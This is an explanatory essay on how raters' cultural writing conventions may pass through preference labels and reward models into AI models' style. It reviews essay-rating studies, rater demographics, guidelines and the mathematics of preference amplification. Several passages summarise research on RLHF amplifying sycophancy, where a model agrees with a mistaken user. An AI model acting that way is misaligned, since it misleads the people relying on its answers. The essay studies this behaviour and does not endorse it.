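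One of the four essays introduced the debate between television and newspapers, went through the advantages and disadvantages of television, and only then concluded that television isn't bad if people use it well. The least experienced group of teachers gave this essay 7.81, and the most experienced gave it 5.72. The least experienced teachers also made more positive comments about its organisation. Shi and colleagues suggest that the others were more sensitive to a breach of English convention.

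But seven of the eight teachers without experience were Chinese, and twelve of the thirteen with the most experience were expatriates, so the gap could come from nationality, years of teaching English composition, or both. The most experienced teachers also rated three other essays more harshly, for reasons such as repetitive sentences. The groups' disagreement over an essay with a late conclusion is suggestive, but one essay in ten can't show that the late conclusion caused it.

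Raters who give an exam candidate the same mark for different reasons can still produce opposite preference labels. For example, one rater might give organisation 70% of the weight and accuracy 30%, while another does the reverse.

| | Organisation | Accuracy | Score from the rater who favours organisation | Score from the rater who favours accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
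| Essay B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The raters have the same average score but would choose opposite essays, so comparing their averages would not reveal the disagreement. Shi's result therefore does not show whether her two groups would have produced the same preference labels.

Some newer evidence suggests that readers from different cultures weight the same criteria differently. Shoghi, Bahrami and colleagues had native speakers of English and Persian mark essays using the public scoring criteria for IELTS, an international English exam. Both groups scored consistently overall, but the English speakers were stricter about organisation in argumentative essays, and the Persian speakers were more sensitive to grammar in both genres tested. A rater's strictness about organisation doesn't show which organisation they prefer, however, because two raters can both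 mark down a disorganised essay and still disagree about where a good one should put its conclusion.

Differences in how readers weight an essay's qualities are not always cultural. Wang describes a 1991 study by Brown in which teachers from English departments and teachers of English as a second language gave similar scores to 112 essays. The English department teachers attached more importance to cohesion and syntax, while the second-language teachers attached more to organisation. Their professional training seems to have been enough to produce this difference.

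### Harsher marks, same preferences

Wang did find a clear difference in scores. Nine Chinese teachers of English and the two groups of Americans marked the same 16 essays, in which Chinese students discussed whether globalisation was harming some countries' cultures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Chinese teachers scored the essays about half a point lower than either American group did.

The reason had much more to do with language accuracy than with contrastive rhetoric. As a group, the Chinese teachers chose language as the worst feature of ten of the essays. They made 64 negative comments about accuracy, compared with 38 from the Americans who had never been to China and 26 from those who had taught there. Wang linked this to the importance of grammar in Chinese schools and to the teachers' experience with more advanced students. The Chinese teachers had taught for an average of 13.6 years,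 compared with about four for the Americans, so here too the effects of culture and experience are hard to separate. Wang also had no essays by other writers for comparison and could not tell whether these teachers were hard on Chinese students or on everyone.

Rao and Liu, in *An investigation into native and non-native teachers’ assessment*, found a similar pattern in China. Native English-speaking teachers scored every essay higher and were more lenient about grammar and sentence structure, while non-native teachers were more lenient about ideas and arguments. The groups differed significantly on only these four of the ten features, which did not include organisation.

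Non-native speakers are not consistently harsher raters. In Shi's study, the native speakers tended to give lower scores. In *Native and Non-native Reactions to ESL Compositions*, 274 English and Japanese speakers, from undergraduates to professors, evaluated compositions by Japanese students. The English speakers were stricter about grammaticality and naturalness.

A general tendency to give low marks would matter to a student but not to a reward model, because it doesn't change which text a rater prefers. If an American rater would give two essays 3.5 and 3.0, and a Chinese rater would give them 3.0 and 2.5, both prefer the same essay. A difference in average scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference in preference labels. It would be stronger evidence if the harsher raters marked some texts down more than others, as they probably did in Wang's study with essays that had more grammatical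 mistakes. Even then, the labels would reflect a preference for correct grammar, not for a particular order of ideas.

### What does rater training do?

The strongest finding of no cultural bias comes from a professional exam. *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment* (Johnson and Lim, 2009) analysed scores from the Michigan English Language Assessment Battery, an English test, and sorted the candidates into 21 language groups. Of the 17 trained raters who had marked the essays, four were not native speakers of English. Two of them spoke Spanish, one spoke Korean, and one spoke both Filipino and a variety of Chinese.

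Johnson and Lim used a statistical method that separates a rater's severity from bias. In simplified form, a score is the writer's ability, minus the rater's general severity, plus a bias term for that rater with that group of writers. For instance, if the Korean-speaking rater usually gave half a point less than other raters, the difference would count as severity. The rater would be biased toward Korean writers if they scored half a point higher than their ability and the rater's severity predicted. The bias terms were small for every rater and every language group, and showed no pattern related to language.

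This study tests the convention hypothesis only indirectly, because Johnson and Lim grouped essays by the writer's first language and did not vary how the essays were organised. If Korean candidates had learned to write English essays in the expected way, a rater who preferred a Korean pattern would have had no reason to favour them. The study also had only one Korean-speaking rater, who according to Wang grew up mostly in the United States, so it was unlikely to detect a national preference.

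The raters' training may have been decisive. Wang describes a 1992 experiment in which Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer compared English teachers with native speakers in other occupations, some with training in scoring and some without. Training significantly affected the scores, but profession did not.

Wang's raters trained by reading the scoring guide for TOEFL, another English exam, along with sample essays at each level. They then scored two practice essays, compared their scores with the official ones and went over the reasons for any discrepancy. Such training makes raters more alike by teaching them one standard, which can include a rhetorical convention. In the TOEFL guide, a top-scoring essay shows "unity, progression, and coherence". An essay one level down may show these too, but with occasional redundancy, digression or unclear connections, so raters have to mark an essay down for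 a digression even if they enjoy it.

Trained raters from different cultures may agree because they never had different preferences, or because they had them and set them aside. Only a comparison with the judgements they make without training could show which is true. Training does not remove every difference, as the half-point gap in Wang's study shows. AI companies also give their raters instructions, so preference labels could reflect a writing convention in those instructions even if no rater personally held it.

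### From learners' essays to fluent answers

In nearly all this research, people marked essays written in a language the writers were still learning. Raters of AI responses usually compare fluent texts, so the essay studies could overstate or understate how much a rater's culture affects these comparisons.

Language errors are the most obvious problem, because they affect how raters judge everything else. Writing instructors may give more weight to grammar than to rhetoric even when they say they value rhetoric more. Kobayashi cites a 1993 study by Sweedler-Brown in which experienced instructors without training in second-language teaching gave more weight to sentence errors than to rhetorical features. Raters may also react to the impression that the writer is a foreigner. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), human raters scored emails by learners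 of Japanese lower than those by native writers, by 1.11 points for fluency but also by 0.57 for the writer's status and 0.49 for solidarity, a measure of social warmth. The penalty did not differ significantly with the learners' first languages.

Good organisation and good English also tend to occur together. In *The Transfer of L1 Rhetoric in L2 Texts*, native English-speaking readers gave higher ratings to Japanese writers' English paragraphs that opened with a topic sentence. But those paragraphs also made better use of phrases such as "for example" and "according to", so the readers may have been rewarding writers who knew more English.

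Organisation might matter more to raters when the texts contain no errors. Wang reports a finding by Cumming, Kantor and Powers that raters paid more attention to rhetoric and ideas, relative to language, in essays they scored high than in those they scored low. If two AI responses are both grammatical and accurate, a rater has fewer other reasons to choose between them, and a mild preference for an early conclusion could decide the choice. The essay studies may therefore underestimate the influence of convention on preference labels.

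*Cross-cultural differences in written discourse patterns* (Kitano, 1990) came closer to this situation by avoiding learners' English. Japanese readers scored six expository pieces from Japanese publications, and American readers scored English translations of them, for qualities including unity, focus and coherence. Kitano expected the Japanese readers to give significantly higher scores, and the Americans to prefer a version of one piece reorganised along English lines. The results were generally not significant, and there was considerable agreement between the two groups.

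Kitano did see signs that the two groups valued different things. They tended to give their high scores to different pieces, much like the two raters in the table. Many Americans complained of poor transitions and a lack of coherence, but Kitano suggested that Japanese readers might see the same writing as concise, with something left implied. The Americans' scores were also closely related to how similar they thought a piece was to English writing. This is hard to interpret because the same people made both judgements, and a reader who dislikes a text may call it foreign for that reason. The instructions also differed. The Americans imagined they were marking work from a first-year writing class, while some of the Japanese readers imagined that ordinary adults had written the pieces.

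People read differently when they are marking. Kobayashi suggests that teachers may give an error-free essay an especially high score to encourage the student, and mark a bad one down severely. A person who asks an assistant about a lease reads the answer to decide what to sign, not to encourage or punish the writer.

Whether readers understand an answer is a separate question from whether they like it. In *The effect of inductively versus deductively organized text*, Spyridakis and Fukuoka (2002) tested American and Japanese readers on expository texts that either put the thesis first or built up to it. The Americans performed equally well with both. If American raters do choose conclusion-first answers, they may simply like them better, rather than have trouble following the alternative.

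## Who supplies the preference labels, and what are they told to reward?

A writing convention can get into preference labels through the raters' own taste, through the developer's guidelines, or because the developer hires only raters who already agree with its staff. Some datasets roughly fit the common suspicion that raters are Westerners who choose the kind of answer they grew up with, but about half the raters who described themselves for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, came from Asia.

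### Where do the raters come from?

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers described the 21 raters who answered a survey as "more likely to be White and American". Two years later, the company's raters looked quite different. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them, fewer than half, answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents (probably four people each), Americans 17% (probably three people), and seven other nationalities 5% each.

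In the original table, 53% of the raters gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers shape their models, mistakenly reports this as the share located in South-East Asia.

Anthropic relied heavily on American workers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It sent its main tasks to about 30 regular workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from the American workforce of Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. OpenAssistant, a public dataset from 2023, used volunteers and covered several languages.

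The best-documented recent example is HelpSteer3, which the chip company Nvidia released in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, while Wang and colleagues' slides on the work give "more than 80 countries". Both country counts are misleading about the English part of the data.

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Samples | Most common locations of raters |
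|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | 8,857 | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

In the general part of the data, which includes most everyday questions, 89% of the raters lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. The common assumption that raters are Western fits this data much better than it fits InstructGPT. But location is a rough guide to writing habits, since a rater who lives in Toronto may have gone to school in Manila.

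The multilingual part can't simply be used to compare cultures either. Its raters were less likely to say that one response was much better than the other, but Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a different company managed them and trained them differently, or because their prompts were easier.

Hardly any public information exists about the raters for the latest commercial assistants. *Decoding Alignment* found nothing further about OpenAI's raters for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record their raters' backgrounds, but they don't show who worked on a commercial product.

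Journalists have found out a little about the wider workforce. Wangari and Vaidyanathan's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* describes a map of outsourced digital workers in 39 African countries, whose employers' contracts often limit what they can disclose. Arends and Cleary, investigating a recruiter called Mindrift, found advertisements for English editors and proofreaders to work as "AI tutors". Applicants normally had to state their language proficiency. Such reports show that people in Africa do a lot of work for AI companies, but not how many of them compare answers. The Kenyan workers in a 2023 *Time* investigation labelled toxic text so that OpenAI could filter it, rather than comparing answers.

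Ordinary users supply comparisons too. On Arena, a public site, visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or call a tie, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two answers to choose between. These people have no employer to satisfy, so their own taste can influence their choices more. But they are self-selected, and Lambert notes that companies may use such votes only to evaluate models, not to train them.

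### What do the guidelines ask for?

Professional raters work from detailed instructions. OpenAI published an excerpt from those it used for InstructGPT's final evaluations. The excerpt lists "writing in clear language" and "not giving overly long or rambling answers, or repeating information from the question" as examples of helpful behaviour. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That ties their judgement to customer service, a genre in which people in many countries may want a quick answer.

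The excerpt has no instruction about where to put the conclusion. The conclusion-first and conclusion-last lease answers are about equally long, and neither repeats the question, so a rater who followed the instructions literally would have no reason to prefer one. But a rater who found the late recommendation tiresome could call that answer rambling, and so use the guideline to justify a preference that the guideline's writers may never have considered.

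HelpSteer3's guidelines are much longer. Raters score each response for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before they say which they prefer. A perfectly helpful response is "to the point without any unnecessary information", and raters tick a box if a response contains irrelevant information or repeats itself. They should generally favour answers that add clarity through relevant explanation or readable formatting, but length alone should usually make no difference.

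These rules favour some conventions over others. A response that gave the tenant two facts and left the recommendation unstated, a style Hinds thought Japanese readers might enjoy, would probably lose marks for missing key information. A digression like Bergson's would count as irrelevant. But an American school essay that states its thesis at the start and restates it at the end could also lose marks for repetition.

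The lease question might not have reached the raters. The guidelines tell them to skip requests for legal or financial advice, so the dataset contains little evidence about how people want an assistant to phrase that kind of recommendation.

Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that guidelines can make raters enforce norms that exclude their own way of speaking. Developers typically tell raters to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency, and in Ugwuanyi's view this promotes standard English even when the raters speak another variety. The argument is theoretical and concerns dialect. HelpSteer3's rules only partly support it, because they require raters to ignore small grammatical errors unless two responses are otherwise equal.

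There is better evidence that instructions to raters can affect an assistant's manner. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed several factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. They didn't test this by changing the instruction. If they were right, their own view of good manners reached the model through raters from at least ten countries.

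### Hiring people who agree

Before OpenAI hired its InstructGPT raters, it asked candidates to rank several responses and compared their rankings with those of its researchers. It looked for about 75% agreement, though this was a soft cutoff and it also considered other skills, such as recognising sensitive content. A candidate from Dhaka who consistently preferred a different way of organising answers could have failed this test. If such candidates were screened out, the preferences of the raters it hired would have varied less than their nationalities suggest.

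*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that developers generally expect raters to be well educated and have excellent English. Judging by the essay studies from Japan, this expectation may further narrow the range of raters' tastes.

To check whether their results depended on the raters they had chosen, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same companies without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%). This suggests that the screening did not create the preference for InstructGPT. But GPT-3 often failed to follow the request at all, so people with very different tastes in organisation could still agree that InstructGPT was better.

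In another check, they divided the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the fifth group. The small drop means the models had learned mostly shared preferences. Every group came from the same screened pool, so the test provides little evidence about the preferences of people the company would have rejected.

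Developers can also remove disagreement after the raters have finished. Three to five people labelled each HelpSteer3 sample on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most. Suppose five raters compare the conclusion-last lease answer with the conclusion-first one and give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2. The average of all five is 0.2, which rounds to a tie, and the reward model was not trained on ties. But the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the three-to-two split becomes a clear preference for the conclusion-first answer.

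This filter usefully removes careless labels, but it can't distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual taste. Wang and colleagues also discarded samples on which even the closest three labels differed widely, partly because such a task might be "overly subjective". They report very high agreement among raters and credit it partly to this filtering, so agreement in the published labels doesn't show that the raters began with the same preferences.

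### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim that raters passed on their own taste concerns the word "delve". In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that he had received an email containing the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. Many Nigerians objected that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing. Alex Hern then suggested in the *Guardian* that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers had taught it to ChatGPT.

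The theory that AI models picked up Nigerian usage from their raters spread quickly. Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024), a post that shares its title with Hern's article, explained that AI companies often outsource labelling to countries like Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. An essay quoted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) instead attributes the usage to the internet text the models were trained on, with no role for raters.

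The evidence that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian is weak. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused in scientific abstracts and looked for them in samples of English from different countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety, but most of the samples contained only about a million words. According to Ugwuanyi, "delve into" appeared between 1.5 and 1.7 times per million words in news writing from 2018 to 2022, so a sample of that size might contain it only once or twice.

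Ugwuanyi checked a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. This counts against treating the word as a Nigerian speciality, but it doesn't quite refute Hern, who was writing about business English and compared Nigeria only with England and the United States. The InstructGPT survey also counts against Hern's theory because it includes no Nigerians, although it was small and covered a model that came before ChatGPT.

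To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward first asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without them. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the theory more support in a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts, a base model and one with further training that included preference training. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the other's. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause, but the second model had also learned from example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate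 the effect of preference training.

The researchers then recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from South-East Asia, to choose between 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the further-trained Llama favoured, and participants chose it 52.4% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, whereas a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.

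Even that small preference is less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test found it highly significant, but the test treated 4,039 ratings as independent even though each participant supplied many of them. They also ran another analysis that allowed for repeated ratings, and its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not a significant difference by the usual standards.

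The experiment also couldn't test the African part of the theory, because it had no Western participants for comparison and Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing "delve". They point out that the participants' age or the task itself could explain a preference for fashionable words. People who skim unfamiliar science, including Americans, may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality.

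The dispute is about vocabulary, and preferring certain words doesn't imply preferring a certain order of ideas. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of a rhetorical figure in which a writer corrects or sharpens a statement, argues that if preference training can spread a word, it can spread a whole construction. The paper describes this as an inference, and extending it to where a conclusion is placed requires a further inference beyond what was measured.

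### When a model supplies the label

GPT-4, rather than human raters, supplied the preference labels for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023. Lambert reports that many new teams now use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human preferences. But Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist human raters in 2025.

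Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, when used as a judge, tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond in a similar way. If GPT-4 had learned to put conclusions first, a new model could pick up the habit from its labels without any person comparing the two lease answers. The habit might have come from raters who worked on an earlier model, or from the text GPT-4 was trained on.

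Developers can also replace some labels with written rules. *A Survey of Large Language Models* reports that during GPT-4's training, the model itself was used as a classifier to check whether responses broke a set of human-written rules, and the result became part of the reward. A rule such as "answer the question directly" would then affect training without passing through a rater, so the rule writer's background would matter instead of the rater's.

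A program that checks a mathematical result, or whether each sentence starts with the letter g as the user asked, does not measure whether an explanation is graceful or abrupt. But developers can still introduce irrelevant patterns when they assemble automatically labeled data. In the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the correct responses put their answers in a box and the incorrect ones put theirs after a heading, so a reward model could pass by preferring boxes.

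These changes weaken the direct link between today's raters and an assistant's style, but they could also make an old convention harder to remove. A company that hired thousands of new raters in Lagos, Seoul and Helsinki would change only the labels that people still supply. Its AI judges would keep applying the preferences they had learned, and its written rules would stay the same until someone rewrote them.

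## How would a rhetorical convention pass from labels into a reward model?

Suppose a company asks raters to compare answers to questions about leases, and most of them prefer the recommendation at the top. For this preference to reach users, some candidate answers must put the recommendation first and others last, and the raters must favour one order. The reward model must learn from their choices to score that order higher, and training must then make the assistant use it more often. The later steps are fairly well understood mathematically, but few researchers have tested whether a cultural convention passes through all of them.

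### From choices to a gap in scores

Raters can reward one order of presentation only when the two responses they compare differ in order. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only comparisons between a response that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the user can raise the average score of one kind relative to the other. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.) The same reasoning applies to any feature a response either has or lacks, such as an opening recommendation.

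If a model drafts conclusion-first answers half the time, about half of its pairs will differ in order. If it drafts them 95% of the time, fewer than 10% of the pairs will differ, and the labels will contain much less information about which order the raters prefer.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, so the reward model fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this amounts to ranking responses by a Borda count, meaning a response's average chance of being chosen over the alternatives. With only two responses, the result is simple. If a share p of the labels favours the first response, then

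reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 67% of labels favour the conclusion-first answer, the gap is ln(0.67/0.33), or 0.71. The gap would be the same whether every rater had a mild preference or a large group with a strong preference outvoted a small one.

But the score also depends on the prompt. If Japanese raters label Japanese prompts and American raters label English ones, the reward model can learn a different score gap for each language without any information about the raters. Pooling the labels causes problems when people with different conventions write in the same language, or when the reward model applies what it learned from English prompts to prompts in other languages.

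### From a gap in scores to a habit

In the last stage of preference training, the training algorithm favours high-scoring responses but penalises the assistant for moving too far from the model it started as. In theory, the best compromise between the two is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

As in the Bradley–Terry formula, x is the prompt, y is a response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained assistant gives that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, called the reference model, gives it. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model, and exp(z) is e raised to the power z. The formula uses ∝, "proportional to", because the probabilities of all possible responses still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

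Under the formula, when there are two responses, training multiplies the starting odds by (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β, so a small β exaggerates the raters' majority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one response, and with β at 0.1 the assistant gives it 99.9999% of the time. If β were 1, an assistant that started with even odds would give it 80% of the time, matching the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that training with no penalty would leave only the majority's preference.

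The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward gap predicts which way an assistant's behaviour moves. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models scored agreeing with the user above correcting them on roughly 30–40% of these questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses increased, the selected response agreed with the user more often on questions where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

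Amplification could also explain how a barely detectable preference among raters becomes a conspicuous pattern in a model's writing. Juzek and Ward's raters chose abstracts full of overused words 52.4% of the time. If that figure were exact, the formula would raise a model's chance of producing the preferred version from 50% to 72% with β at 0.1, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.01. But their result for "nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation well. The word showed the largest increase in the trained model, yet when it appeared in the abstract with more of the overused words, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to raters. Either those raters differed from the ones who supplied Llama's labels, or something else made the model use the word more.

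### Two groups of readers and one assistant

Suppose two groups read the lease answers, which differ only in order. In group A, 70% choose the conclusion-first answer, compared with 40% in group B. A company whose users come equally from both groups could recruit 90% of its raters from group A, or half from each group. The table shows what happens in each case if β is 0.1 and the reference model writes each order half the time.

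| | 90% of raters from group A | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring conclusion-first | 67% | 55% |
| Reward gap | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Assistant writes conclusion-first | 99.9% of the time | 88% of the time |
| Group A users who get the order they did not want | 30% | 35% |
| Group B users who get the order they did not want | 60% | 58% |
| All users who get the order they did not want | 45% | 46% |

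Balancing the raters doesn't help here. The even pool still has a small majority for conclusion-first, and training turns it into a large one. The assistant writes some conclusion-last answers, but it gives them to users at random, including many in group A who don't want them. Group B gains about 2 percentage points and group A loses about 5.

An assistant that gave each group the order most of its members prefer would do better. It would still give 30% of group A and 40% of group B, or 35% of all users, the order they don't prefer, because people disagree within groups as well as between them.

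The choice of raters can still matter a great deal, because it determines which order most labels favour. In this example, the majority flips when group A supplies less than a third of the raters. If 90% of raters came from group B, only 43% of labels would favour putting the conclusion first. The assistant would then use that order about 6% of the time, and 68% of group A would get the order they did not want. A company could therefore make its pool of raters much more diverse and see almost no change, while a small adjustment near the one-third threshold could reverse which order the assistant usually uses.

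All these numbers depend on assumptions that real training meets only roughly:

- The assistant has only two possible answers, and the reward model learns the raters' shares exactly.
- Training reaches the theoretical optimum. Shapira and colleagues warn that real reward models learn from limited data and that the limits of the model and its computing budget constrain training.
- Each label comes from one rater. If the company took a majority vote of three, 67% support would become about 75% before training began.
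- Users want the same orders as raters from their group, and every mismatch counts equally. In practice, a late recommendation might infuriate one reader and barely bother another.
- The reference model starts even. If it already wrote conclusion-first answers 90% of the time, the balanced pool would raise this to 98.5%. If it wrote them 10% of the time, the same labels would raise it only to 45%.

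An assistant's style depends partly on the reference model that training starts from, so raters may not be to blame for it. Two companies could use identical labels and still end up with assistants that mostly write in opposite orders, if their reference models had learned different habits from text or example answers.

### When would nothing pass?

The most obvious barrier is a lack of variety among the candidates, and a model's answers to the same prompt do often resemble one another. The reference model's existing behaviour also limits the final stage. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift in a behaviour shrinks towards zero as the reference model gets closer to always or never doing it. Under the formula, a response with zero probability at the start still has zero probability at the end, however high its score.

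But a reward model may favor one style over another even if it has seen no relevant comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained one after deleting every sample that contained bold text. When they tested it on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in bold type, it still scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time. A reward model might likewise score conclusion-last answers lower because they resemble something else raters disliked, such as answers that never reach a conclusion.

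Nothing passes either if raters disagree at random, because a 50–50 split gives a gap of zero. Real splits, though, are rarely exactly even. If 100 labels from indifferent raters came out 55 to 45 by chance, the formula would turn that difference into an 88% habit. With 10,000 labels, the split would typically be nearer 50.5%, which would produce a habit of only 55%. Large datasets therefore offer some protection against learning conventions that no rater holds.

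Careless labels weaken a preference in the data but don't remove it. Suppose 70% of attentive raters choose conclusion-first, but half the labels are random clicks. The overall share falls to 60%, and with β at 0.1 the assistant still writes conclusion-first 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used Anthropic dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to noise. So a high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the labels lack a consistent convention.

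Other features of a response can also outweigh order. If raters always prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, and the candidates nearly always differ in accuracy, the labels will contain little evidence about order. Order still has some influence unless raters ignore it when two answers are equally accurate, or such pairs are too rare for the reward model to learn from.

A reward model could also learn the wrong feature when two features occur together. If conclusion-first responses are also shorter, the model could learn to favour short responses when raters were responding to the order, or to favour conclusion-first responses when raters were responding to the length. Its scores on new prompts would depend on which feature it had learned.

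A few outstanding responses can reverse the outcome. Imagine that every conclusion-first answer scores 2, while nine in ten conclusion-last answers score 1 and the tenth, unusually thorough, scores 4. Conclusion-first answers have the higher average, 2 against 1.3. But exp(r/β) grows so fast that with β at 0.1 the assistant would write the thorough conclusion-last answer almost every time. Shapira and colleagues show that average scores reliably predict the direction of change only when training pressure is weak. A reward model's average preference for one order may therefore not predict which order the assistant will use.

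### What happens when researchers plant a preference?

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a presentational habit can pass from labels to a reward model and on to an assistant. They deleted the samples that contained bold text or lists, then added a small number of artificial labels in which the chosen response had one of these features and the rejected response was the same text without it.

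| Artificial labels as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

They then used these reward models to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and trained a version of Llama 3 on the choices with DPO. The trained models used bold text and lists even more often than the original, which already used both frequently. This happened even with the reward model trained without artificial labels.

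So a very small share of the labels can change what a reward model favours, and the assistant can pick up the change. But the preference in this experiment was unusually easy to learn, because the artificial labels were unanimous and the answers in each pair differed only in formatting. Labels that reflect a cultural convention would come from raters who partly disagree, and the answers they compare would also differ in facts, length and tone. It is also easier to detect asterisks around a word than to recognise that an answer's main point comes at the end. The experiment's percentages are therefore no guide to how much of a real convention a reward model would learn.

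### What happens when the raters change?

A more direct test is to train otherwise similar models on labels from different groups of people. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompts and responses. Participants in both countries rated texts from the same collection. The researchers machine-translated the texts for those in Germany and had a native speaker check the translation.

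Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results, after checking that its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences, of about 3 to 5 percentage points, were statistically significant. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on liberals' or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness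 had none on toxicity.

Changing the group of raters can therefore change a model, at least slightly, but the direction of the change is harder to interpret. Black participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. Perhaps ratings from people who were already satisfied changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may also have been closer to some groups' standards than to others'.

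How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only the responses on which all raters agreed. The difference between the first two methods is about twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

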